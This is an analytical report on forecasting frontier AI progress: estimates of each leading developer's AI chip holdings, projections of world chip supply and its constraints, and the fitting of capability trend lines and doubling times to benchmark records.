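Estimates of Google's total chip count are fairly reliable, but Google DeepMind's share of those chips is largely guesswork. Epoch AI starts from the 4.98 million H100e that Google had bought by the end of 2025 and assumes that 69% were running, or 3.42 million. The only firm figure for how Google divides its computing power comes from its chief financial officer, who has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud.

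DeepMind's models use part of each half. Google Cloud serves Gemini to businesses, while the other half includes DeepMind's research and Gemini's consumer products. Epoch guesses that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest:

0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

Applied to 3.42 million H100e, that gives about 1.58 million. The 90% interval for the overall share runs from 32% to 67%.

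Some evidence suggests that DeepMind uses a large share of Google's compute. In 2025 Alphabet, Google's parent, reported $16.8 billion under a heading that consists mostly of shared AI research. OpenAI's research expenses that year were $19 billion, but each dollar buys Google more computing because it designs its own chips and pays no cloud company's margin. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, attributes about 40% of Google's total compute to DeepMind's training alone. Epoch notes that this is hard to reconcile with the chief financial officer's statement, because DeepMind's training and consumer products together would leave little for Google's other internal uses.

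Meta discloses even less about how it splits its computing power between its AI laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and its recommender systems. It owned about 2.31 million H100e, and Epoch assumes 74% of that was running. Analysts on a podcast in mid-2025 put the recommenders' share at 50–60%, and SemiAnalysis assigns about half of that year's new chips to the laboratory. Epoch puts the laboratory's share at 52%, with a range from 33% to 81%, and calls the choice "pretty rough". A small allowance for rented chips brings the estimate for the laboratory to 996,000 H100e.

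Better data on chip sales would narrow either interval only slightly, and much less than even a brief statement from Google or Meta about how it divides its computing power internally.

### Which developer had the most

These are the estimates for the end of 2025 from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Developer | Median, H100e | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
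| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Its own power disclosure |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips and a guessed share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | OpenAI's memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips and a guessed share |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX's filings and satellite images |

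Epoch's documentation gives an estimate of 635,000 for SpaceXAI, with an interval from 587,000 to 787,000. This version of the estimate includes a one-in-three chance that part of an extension to SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre was already running in December.

The published intervals are enough for a rough calculation of how likely each ranking is. Suppose that the logarithm of each developer's capacity follows a normal distribution and that the errors are independent. The spread s for each developer, and the probability that A had more than B, are then

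s = ln(upper end ÷ lower end) ÷ 3.29

P(A > B) = Φ( ln(median A ÷ median B) ÷ √(s_A² + s_B²) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and 3.29 is the width of a 90% interval in standard deviations. The probability that OpenAI was ahead of DeepMind is only 62%, and the probability that Anthropic was ahead of Meta is 68%, so the data barely support either ranking. The probability is 92% that OpenAI was ahead of Anthropic and 94% that Meta was ahead of SpaceXAI.

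Epoch is justifiably more confident than this about OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI had raised much more money by then, and the two estimates share errors, as index scores do. For example, if Nvidia's servers draw more power than Epoch assumes, both developers had fewer chips than estimated. The estimates for DeepMind and Meta also share a source of error, the delay before chips start running.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers only the largest American developers, and no comparable figures exist for Alibaba, Moonshot or DeepSeek. Its figures are also out of date, especially for SpaceXAI and Anthropic, because Anthropic now rents computing power from SpaceXAI's parent company.

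### From capacity to training compute

The split of computing capacity between research, training and serving users varies by developer and year. The figures below are shares of compute spending. Those for OpenAI in 2024 and 2025, Anthropic in 2025, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai come from Epoch AI. Those for Anthropic in 2026 come from Tom's Hardware.

| Developer | Period | Research and training | Serving users |
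|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | 74% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | About half | About half |
| Anthropic | 2025 | 60% | 40% |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | At least 66% | At most 34% |
| MiniMax | First nine months of 2025 | 79% | 21% |
| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | 95% | 5% |

The OpenAI figure for 2024 depends on an accounting assumption. Documents shown to investors listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving users and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch assumed two years, so it doubled the research figure to $2 billion, for a total of $5 billion on research and training.

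Anthropic's research share rose even though its revenue grew fourteenfold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026. This may be partly because Anthropic had too few chips to meet demand from customers, which limited how much it spent on serving them. The research figure also includes Anthropic's own use of Claude, so not all of it went into making new models.

Only a minority of research compute goes into the final training run, the one that produces a released model. The rest pays for experiments, synthetic data and models that never come out. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the final runs' share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. MiniMax and Z.ai had disclosed their research spending when they listed in Hong Kong. Denain and Wu matched that spending to the models that each company released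 about a quarter later, and estimated what training each model had cost:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that training achieves, estimated at 15–35% for most training. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Epoch AI had better evidence about the cluster than about the total FLOP used in training, so it estimated the cost from 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Values near the middle of these ranges (70,000 chips for 120 days at $2) give about $400 million, most of the roughly $500 million that OpenAI spent on all its final training runs in the period.

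The share was small at all three companies, even though their research budgets ranged from $141 million to $5 billion. The differences between their shares are much less certain. MiniMax's higher share would fit the idea that followers can copy what works and skip some experiments, but about 40% of its estimated training cost comes from one video model whose compute is poorly known. Without its video models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, close to Z.ai's. These are all shares of spending. Final runs probably make up a larger share of the FLOP, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

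Suppose OpenAI kept its 1.74 million H100e for a year, used half for research and a tenth of that half for final training runs, and trained in 8-bit arithmetic at 30% utilisation. Its final runs would total 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 43 times the training compute of Llama 3.1-405B. Using MiniMax's share instead of a tenth raises the total to 3.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Using 16-bit arithmetic, which runs at half the speed, lowers the original total to 0.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. These choices alone create a 4.5-fold range of uncertainty, wider than the 90% interval for OpenAI's capacity. If a tenfold increase in compute added 10 points of capability, as in the earlier hypothetical example, that range would correspond to 6.5 points, or more than five months of lag, in a forecast.

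A developer can also change how it splits compute between research and final training runs from one model to the next. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A forecaster who scaled up GPT-4.5's training compute in line with OpenAI's budget would have wrongly predicted an increase for GPT-5.

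### Closed models released in 2026

Outsiders have very little data on the computing power used for the closed models that now lead the rankings. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes the data on closed frontier models as limited after early 2025, and Costa's audit found no compute estimates for the 2026 models. Anthropic's prospectus gives total spending but not capacity in gigawatts, a breakdown by type of chip, or how the company divides its compute between training, research and serving.

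Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If 10–23% of that went to final training runs, as at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, those runs cost between $0.6 billion and $1.4 billion. But those shares date from 2024 and 2025, and Anthropic's heavy internal use of Claude may have lowered its share. The spending total also covers an unknown number of models, so it does not give the training compute of Claude Fable 5 or any other single release.

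## Projecting chip supply and each developer's share of it

A forecast of several developers' computing power can start from the total. The forecaster projects the world's stock of AI chips and then divides it:

developer's capacity = world's operating stock × developer's share

Total chip supply is easier to forecast than each developer's share of it, because chip sales are better documented than any one developer's chip holdings. Forecasts of the shares are constrained by the fact that they must add up to one.

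### The world's stock of chips

Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but fewer were running. If a chip takes one quarter to go from delivery to operation, the chips running at the end of the year were the 16 million H100e sold by the end of September. If it takes two quarters, about 12 million H100e were running. The cloud company CoreWeave reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. This favours the 16 million figure, although chip makers sometimes record a sale before the cloud company has the hardware.

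Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind these totals, span a factor of about two. The database leaves out smaller chip designers and does not subtract retired chips. Retirement matters little while sales grow this fast, because most of the stock is less than two years old.

Estimates of growth differ depending on what they measure. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* found that the total stock of AI computing power had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* measured the computing power sold each quarter, which has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023. The stock is the sum of past sales, so if sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, the stock's growth will fall towards the same rate. It has already fallen from about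 3 times in 2025 to 2.6 times in the year to mid-2026.

Projecting sales and adding them to the existing stock is therefore safer than extending the stock's trend. Epoch's totals imply sales of about 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. Growth of 2.5 times a year is 26% a quarter, which gives sales of 5.0, 6.3, 8.0 and 10.0 million in the four quarters of 2026. The stock then reaches 49 million H100e at the end of 2026 and 123 million a year later. If the stock kept growing 3 times a year, it would reach 60 million and 180 million on those dates.

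The sales projection gives 31 million H100e for mid-2026. Applying Epoch's 2.6-fold annual growth to the mid-2025 figure of 12 million gives the same result, but both numbers rest on the same sales data, so the match confirms only the arithmetic. If chips start running one to two quarters after they are sold, between 31 and 39 million H100e would be running at the end of 2026.

Epoch AI sees some evidence that sales growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant. It may also reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026.

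### What limits supply

Money, electricity, memory and packaging can each hold the growth rate down, and the scarcest one sets it.

AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so capital spending must grow about 1.9 times a year for the computing power sold to grow 2.5 times. The largest cloud companies had been raising their spending by about 70% a year, enough for computing power to grow 2.2 times, but they have since sped up. According to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier. If prices followed their usual trend and chips kept the same share of spending, computing power could grow 2.8 times. Another year of 1.9 times growth in spending would take the five companies from an annual rate of $920 billion to almost $1.8 trillion.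 Analysts expect well over $1 trillion in 2027, which may or may not be enough.

All of the five except Microsoft now spend more on capital projects than their operations bring in, so further growth depends partly on borrowing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's case to argue that borrowing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders have since committed $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of Google's TPUs, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. Another $15.2 billion pays for data centres, and Google backs the rent.

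The case shows that lenders will finance a young company when a large supplier carries much of the risk, but it is weaker evidence that they would do so at a larger scale. Broadcom and its financial partners want to support more than 20 GW of such projects through 2028. At the same price per gigawatt, the chips alone could cost almost $700 billion. Broadcom and Google would then have to guarantee far more debt, or lenders would have to accept more risk than they have so far.

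Electricity limits growth in a similar way. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's fleet went from about 500 H100e per megawatt at the end of 2023 to about 900 two years later, a gain of a third each year. With efficiency improving at that rate, a chip stock that grows 2.5 times a year needs 1.9 times as much power each year. If the world's fleet matched OpenAI's efficiency, powering all chips sold would take 22 GW at the end of 2025 and 76 GW at the end of 2027. A gigawatt of data centre costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so the extra 54 GW would cost about $2 trillion, roughly in line with the spending figures above. If power grew only 1.5 times a year, computing capacity would double each year.

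Sites with a large grid connection are scarce, and many candidates campaigned against data centres in the November 2026 elections, which gave Democrats both houses of Congress. The shortage of sites may constrain large developers first. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is faster than the world's stock of computing power is growing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) had put the doubling time for the leading machines at nine months.

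Memory and packaging limit how many AI chips can be made. Each chip needs fast memory beside its processor, and advanced packaging joins the two. Better designs can partly make up for a shortage of either. Broadcom shipped 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but twice as much computing power, because the newer chips are faster. As a hypothetical example, if packaging output grew by a factor of 1.6 a year and the computing power of each chip grew by a factor of 1.25, total computing power would double each year.

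A memory shortage also raises prices. Memory makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024. A 20% rise in memory prices therefore adds almost 13% to component costs. If chip designers raised their prices in proportion, a fixed budget would buy 11% fewer chips, and growth of 2.5 times a year would fall to 2.2 times.

These calculations are rough, but it seems reasonable to expect the stock to grow by a factor of 2 to 3 each year. At that rate, between 80 and 180 million H100e will have been sold by the end of 2027.

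### Shares at the end of 2025

Dividing Epoch AI's estimates for the five developers by the running stock gives these shares.

| Developer | H100e | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 4% | 5% |
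| All five | 6.13 million | 38% | 51% |

In May 2026, Epoch AI concluded that the five developers together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute. Based on its later estimates for each developer, their combined share is less than half if chips take one quarter to install and slightly more than half if they take two. The rest goes to smaller developers, companies that run open-weight models, and uses such as recommender systems, video and biology.

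Location limits some developers' shares of the chip supply. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72% of the computing power delivered since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek have to share that 10% with every other Chinese user, unless they rent chips abroad.

### How fast developers' spending grows

Anthropic's spending on compute is roughly quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is roughly tripling, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate close to $40 billion.

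Anthropic's spending growth has varied widely around the average. Its reported spending grew 5.8 times to $2.5 billion in 2024 and 2.7 times to $6.8 billion in 2025, and has since grown at a rate of nearly 5 times a year. If it grows between 2.7 and 5.8 times over the coming year, an annual rate of $40 billion would become $108 billion to $232 billion. OpenAI's spending rose 2.4 times in 2025, and the roughly $50 billion it has committed for 2026 would be about three times the 2025 figure.

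Spending growth also has to be converted into chips:

growth in capacity = growth in spending ÷ growth in price per H100e-hour

Fourfold spending buys 5.2 times the capacity if the price of computing falls in line with the usual 30% gain in cost-effectiveness, but only 3.1 times if the price rises by 30%, as the price of a GPU-hour did in early 2026. Anthropic's recent bills probably include some of this inflation. Demand exceeded the capacity it had booked, so it bought $5 billion of short-term computing at well above its long-term prices, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*.

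A developer's contracts can be used to check the trend in its spending. If Anthropic's spending kept growing 4 times a year, it would spend about $100 billion in the twelve months from October 2026. Its prospectus lists commitments of about $895 billion, almost all for computing, but only about $70 billion is due within a year. Spending only that much would mean growth of about 2.3 times. Anthropic usually books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so the contracts suggest slower growth than the trend. But the $70 billion is a minimum, because Anthropic can buy more at short notice and also plans to spend at least $145 billion on Google and AMD chips under deals without fixed amounts.

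OpenAI's own plans also suggest slower growth. It expects "low double-digit" gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2027. If that means 12 GW by the end of the year, its capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2025, down from threefold a year in the two years before.

### When the shares add up to more than one

A developer that grows faster than the world's stock takes a larger share each year:

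share after t years = share now × (developer's growth ÷ world's growth)ᵗ

Epoch AI gives the example of two leading developers that together hold 20% of the world's stock of AI computing power and quadruple their own each year while the world's stock triples. Their share grows by a third each year, so they would hold 41% after two and a half years, 84% after five, and every AI chip in the world after 5.6. These results depend heavily on how fast the world's stock grows. If it grew 2.5 times a year, the rate found more recently for chip sales, the pair would hold 65% after two and a half years and 100% after 3.4.

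Forecasting each developer's computing capacity separately can hide the fact that the forecasts add up to more than the world's supply. Suppose capacity grows in line with spending, so that OpenAI's triples each year from 11% of the world's stock and Anthropic's quadruples from 7%, while the stock itself grows by a factor of 2.5 each year. After five years, OpenAI would have 27% of the stock and Anthropic 78%, a total of 105%, leaving no chips for Google, Meta or any Chinese developer.

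Before then, either chip production must speed up to match the leading developers' growth, or their growth must fall to the world's rate. Matching growth of 4 times a year would require capital spending to roughly triple every year, even with chips becoming more cost-effective. Spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $9 trillion in 2029, about 9% of today's gross world product. Epoch considers such growth feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. If the leaders slowed instead, progress would continue, since the stock of computing power would still be growing and chips improving. If each tenfold increase in compute added 10 points on the ECI, the invented figure used earlier, a drop in growth from 4 to 2.5 times a year would reduce a developer's gains by about 2 points a year.

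A forecaster can build the constraint in by treating each growth rate as what a buyer wants and then scaling all the buyers down to the chips that exist:

share of developer i = sᵢ · gᵢᵗ ÷ (sum of sⱼ · gⱼᵗ over all buyers)

Here s is a buyer's share today and g is the yearly growth it seeks. "All buyers" has to include everyone outside the leading group. In the example, if everyone else seeks growth of 2.3 times a year, total demand grows 2.5 times in the first year, matching the growth in supply. After five years, the rule gives Anthropic 49%, OpenAI 17% and everyone else 34%. By then each buyer gets only 63% of what it wanted.

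This rule spreads a shortage evenly, which real markets do not do. Buyers with long contracts get their chips first, and those who rely on short-term rentals lose out or pay more. These contracts also slow newcomers, because much of the compute the leaders do not use is already committed to other buyers. A better forecast would assign the contracted chips first and apply the rule to the remainder.

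### Chips that move between rivals

Five cloud companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so their shares can change suddenly when an owner signs a new contract, even if the world's total stays the same.

SpaceX's decision to rent out Colossus 1 is the clearest case. The deal moved 280,000 H100e, cutting SpaceXAI's capacity by 46% and raising Anthropic's by 24% relative to estimates for the end of 2025. Anthropic's capacity went from 1.9 times SpaceXAI's to 4.4 times. A forecaster with a separate trend line for each developer would have missed both changes or, after hearing of the deal, might have raised Anthropic's line without lowering SpaceXAI's.

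SpaceXAI's loss of share may be temporary. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX up to $15 billion a year to rent Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. At $38 billion a gigawatt, a year's rent at that maximum would pay for about 0.4 GW of new data centre. SpaceXAI has also been aiming for about 1.4 million H100e at Colossus 2.

Google is similarly both a rival of Anthropic, through DeepMind, and a supplier, to which Anthropic has committed about $121 billion. While TPUs are scarce, each one that Anthropic uses is one that DeepMind can't. But both developers can gain when Broadcom ships more TPUs than expected. A joint forecast needs to account for both effects, because an error in total TPU supply shifts the estimates of both developers' capacity in the same direction, while an error in how Google divides the chips shifts them in opposite directions.

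Amazon's chips raise less of a conflict, because none of Amazon's models is among the leaders. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reports that Anthropic will spend more than $100 billion over a decade for up to 5 GW of capacity. Even at the efficiency of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, 5 GW would supply 3.8 million H100e, more than three times what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. The target for 2026 is 1 GW of Trainium online, and the rest will take several years to arrive, so a forecaster should not add all 5 GW when the deal is announced.

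### How the unit changes the forecast

All of these shares are in H100e. Li found that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, but the first figure uses a different unit, Epoch's Inference Performance Index. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each request has 262,000 tokens of stored context and adds about 1,000 new ones, so it reflects memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. In *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the Russian technology site iXBT reports a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1 for the 4.6-fold growth.

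Most of the difference comes from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which by mid-2026 provided half of the world's 8-bit compute but 73% of its agent capacity. Per H100e, Blackwell chips therefore provide 2.7 times as much agent capacity as other chips do on average. A developer with 10% of the world's H100e would have almost 15% of the agent capacity if all its chips were Blackwells, and just over 5% if none were.

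The 4.6-fold growth is unlikely to continue for another year. The step from Nvidia's H200 to the GB300, a Blackwell chip, raised agent capacity per chip eightfold, but Epoch expects the next step, to Rubin, to raise it only 2.2-fold. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier. If additions keep growing at that rate, total capacity will grow about 3.6-fold in the year to mid-2027. These figures are theoretical. In a test with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half of its calculated throughput.

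H100e remains the more useful unit for forecasting the size of a training run, while agent capacity is more relevant to how many customers a developer can serve, and so to its revenue. Both forecasts depend on how the developer divides its chips between training and serving customers. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* warns that demand may soon outrun supply, especially for agents that work with long contexts, and that access to the best models would then cost more. A developer without enough capacity for its customers has to turn some of them away or take chips from research. If newer chips let it serve the same customers with fewer H100e, it can use the rest for training, and its next model may improve even though its share of the world's chips has not changed.

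## Extrapolating capability trends for the frontier and for single developers

The simplest capability forecast is a straight line. The forecaster takes the models that set a new record when they came out, fits

y = a + b · t

where y is the score, t the release date and b the growth in points a year, and reads the line off at a later date. The fit to the recent frontier is close. The 13 reasoning models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026 typically lie 1.2 points from their line, about a month of progress.

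### Growth rates of the frontier

Ho and colleagues found that the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year on their scale, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. One unit is about 24 ECI points, so this rate can be compared with later estimates from Epoch AI.

| Estimate | Period | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, one line | To late 2025 | 13 (95% interval 11–16) |
| Epoch AI, two joined lines | December 2021 to April 2024 | 8.3 (90% interval 6–11) |
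| Epoch AI, two joined lines | April 2024 to December 2025 | 15.5 (90% interval 13–18) |
| Epoch AI, non-reasoning models | March 2023 to February 2025 | 6 |
| Epoch AI, reasoning models | September 2024 to June 2026 | 14 |

The growth rates of 13 and 14 points per year agree less well than they seem to, because the 13 averages a slow period and a fast one. Even so, the two trend lines give similar forecasts for October 2028. Ho and colleagues projected 4.4 units, or about 192 ECI points, and Epoch's line for reasoning models reaches 195. The uncertainty is much larger than that difference, since the 95% interval for the growth rate alone produces a range of 16 points over three years, which is more than a year of progress.

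All these rates come from editions of the index that came before the Bayesian revision of November 2026, so a forecaster who uses the new scores has to refit the line. The two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, are always 20 points apart and were released 413 days apart, so the pace between them is 17.7 points a year in every edition. The revision can change the pace only before June 2024 and after August 2025, and the later period matters more for a forecast.

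### Doubling times of the time horizon

METR's time horizon grows exponentially, so forecasters fit a line to its logarithm and report a doubling time. The answer depends on where the line starts. Epoch AI lists METR's horizons for models released up to November 2025. Least-squares lines through the record-setting models in that list give these doubling times:

- 6.2 months, starting with GPT-2 in November 2019
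- 5.7 months, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023
- 4.6 months, starting with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024

The start date matters because a trend line that includes the plateau from March 2023 to May 2024 is flatter. GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes at the start of that period, and the best model in the list had reached only 8.6 minutes by the end. METR's researchers, whom Ho and colleagues cite, thought the doubling time may have shortened from 7 months to 4 during 2024.

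Small differences in doubling time lead to large differences in the forecast. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4.8 hours in November 2025. Two years later, the horizon would be about 70 hours with the longest of these doubling times and about 180 hours with the shortest. The starting point is also uncertain, since the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 1.8 to 20 hours.

The index supports the faster rate. If 5 ECI points correspond to one doubling, growth of 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months. Ho and colleagues describe their rate as a doubling about every 5 months, although their formula gives 4 months.

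### The break of 2024 and the choice of window

A forecaster has to decide how much past data to include. When Ho and colleagues fitted the frontier's trend with a line that could change slope once, the best-fitting date for the change was April 2024, with growth of 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after. Epoch AI repeated the analysis with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 dates, fitted two lines that met at each one, and chose the date with the smallest squared error, 8 April 2024.

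The evidence for a change of pace is good but not overwhelming, because only 17 of the 149 models set records. Epoch found the data 5.7 times as probable under two lines with a break between them as under a single line (a Bayes factor of 5.7). The speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold.

The date is much less certain, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. April 2024 is also five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are the most obvious cause of the acceleration. The estimate may be early because the method requires the trend lines before and after the change to meet, which rules out a sudden jump. Epoch AI's later analysis fits reasoning and non-reasoning models separately, and its reasoning line is already 4.7 points above the other in September 2024. Those two lines cross in early February 2024 when extended backwards. If the frontier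 did jump in September, the method would have to start the steeper line months too early.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports the version with a jump. It compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability, judging each curve mainly by how well it predicted results up to six months ahead. On the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall, and the reasoning line was two to three times as steep. Several curves that keep accelerating did almost as well on individual measures. They give similar forecasts for the next few months but very different ones for 2030.

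A single straight line best fitted the fourth measure, an index built from WeirdML. WeirdML allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in slope would be hard to see. The three measures that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and developers can train models by trial and error. Progress in law or management may not have sped up as much.

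September 2024 is the most defensible starting point for a trend in the general index. Other starting points give different growth rates when a straight line is drawn from an earlier record-setting model to Claude Fable 5, which took the lead in June 2026. Starting with GPT-4 gives 11.2 points a year, and starting with GPT-5 in August 2025 gives 14.9. Starting with GPT-5 Pro two months later gives 18.2, because that model barely improved on GPT-5. Extended from Fable 5 to the end of 2027, the slowest of these rates puts the frontier at 180 and the fastest puts it at 191.

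### Detecting the next break

The frontier's pace could change again. Ho and colleagues tested how quickly their method would detect an acceleration, using simulated benchmark scores in which the pace of progress suddenly doubled. The method fits a line with one bend, estimating the date of the bend from the data, and flags an acceleration if the slope after the bend is more than a set multiple of the slope before it. With moderate noise, it detected the doubling within two to three months.

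It also raised false alarms. In simulations with no change of pace, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the pace has really doubled and the method never misses a real doubling. After an alarm, the chance of a real doubling is then

0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.38) ≈ 23%

So an alarm is a reason to look for other evidence, such as a new training method or a jump in several developers' scores, before doubling the growth rate. Noise matters most for detection speed. Raising it from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

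A strict threshold has the opposite weakness, in that it can miss an acceleration. Ho and colleagues were looking for a twofold change, but the 2024 acceleration measured 1.95-fold in the real data, even with a year and a half of later scores.

### Trend lines for single developers

OpenAI has the longest record, but its growth rate still depends on which models one picks. In Epoch AI's data as of 1 September 2026, its best score rose by 11.5 points a year from o1 to GPT-5, and by 14.1 from o1 to GPT-5.5 Pro. Refitting the index also changes the rate, which was 12.1 points a year from o1 to GPT-5 in the edition with data to December 2025.

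The next table uses least squares to fit the same kind of line to each developer's own records, starting with the developer's first model in Epoch's reasoning group. That group includes every model released after February 2025. Models released within a day of each other count as one. The rates are calculated from Epoch's scores and are not published estimates.

| Developer | Own records | Points a year | 90% interval | Rate without the first record |
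|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10 | 14.1 | 13–16 | 13.5 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 15.5 | 13–18 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek | 7 | 9.7 | 8–11 | 10.6 |
| Google DeepMind | 6 | 12.4 | 8–17 | 9.7 |
| Alibaba | 6 | 11.8 | 8–16 | 11.2 |
| SpaceXAI | 6 | 11.7 | 8–16 | 10.6 |
| Moonshot | 5 | 15.5 | 12–19 | 15.9 |
| Meta | 4 | 17.0 | 13–22 | 7.7 |

Seven of the eight intervals include the frontier's 14 points a year, so there is little evidence that these developers are improving at different speeds. Anthropic is improving an estimated 1.4 points a year faster than OpenAI, with a standard error of 1.7. DeepSeek is the exception, at an estimated 9.7 points a year, but it gained almost 6 points between April and August 2026, more than that rate would have produced.

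Meta's rate is almost meaningless. Its first record is Llama 4 Maverick from April 2025, and its next, Muse Spark, came a year later and scored almost 20 points higher. Without Llama 4, the rate falls by more than half and is based on three models released within four months.

A rough formula shows how much data a useful rate requires. If n releases are spread evenly over T years and typically lie s points from the line, the standard error of the growth rate is about

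s · √12 ÷ (T · √n)

If a developer's scores scatter by 2 points around its trend, the estimated rate of improvement from four releases in one year has an error of 3.5 points a year. With eight releases over two years, the error falls to 1.2 points a year. Lengthening the window reduces the error more than adding releases does, but a longer window is also more likely to include a break in the trend. A joint forecast can reduce the error by pulling each developer's estimated rate towards the average for all developers.

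### Records and release dates

Fitting a trend only to record scores tends to overstate the true frontier, because a model is more likely to set a record if its score is too high. Suppose several models are equally good and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of two scores is then 1.1 points too high on average, and the best of eight is 2.8 points too high. If the number of developers near the front grew from two to eight over two years, the measured frontier would rise by almost a point a year even if the models did not improve.

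Records also leave out periods without progress. Google's best score did not change between Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 and Gemini 3.7 Flash in August, although Google released several models in between. A line fitted to the records has no data points from those six months. One remedy is to carry each developer's best score forward day by day and fit the line to the daily values.

Daily values can make growth look faster than it is when developers start releasing models more often. If a developer's underlying capability grows steadily, its best released model is on average half a release interval out of date. At 14 points a year, that lag is 3.5 points for a developer that releases a model every six months and 1.2 points for one that releases every two months. Switching from the six-month schedule to the two-month one therefore adds a one-time 2.3 points, which would look like faster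 growth in a line fitted to a short window. To avoid this, Epoch AI also fitted its curves to straight lines drawn between successive records. Its main conclusions were the same with every method it used to prepare the data.

Release dates matter most when the forecast is for one developer on one day. OpenAI's trend line gave a score of 165.2 for 1 September 2026, which was 3.5 points too high because the company's best released model was still GPT-5.5 Pro, at 161.7. The line still described OpenAI's progress well; Lee reported 166 for GPT-6 Astra later that month.

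The frontier rises more smoothly than a single developer's best score because several developers contribute to it. When one is between releases, another often sets a record. After o1 in December 2024, no new record up to June 2026 raised the frontier by more than 3.2 points. But each of the eight developers improved its own best score by at least 4.8 points in a single step between December 2024 and August 2026. If all but one of the leading developers fell behind, the frontier would become as uneven as the remaining developer's progress and harder to forecast.

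### Changes of lead

In Epoch AI's data, 17 models took the top place between February 2024 and June 2026. The 16 that had lost it by June held it for a median of 48 days. Before that, GPT-4 led for roughly a year, and Bogaart and colleagues note that no later model has come close. The longest lead since, by o1, lasted a little over three months.

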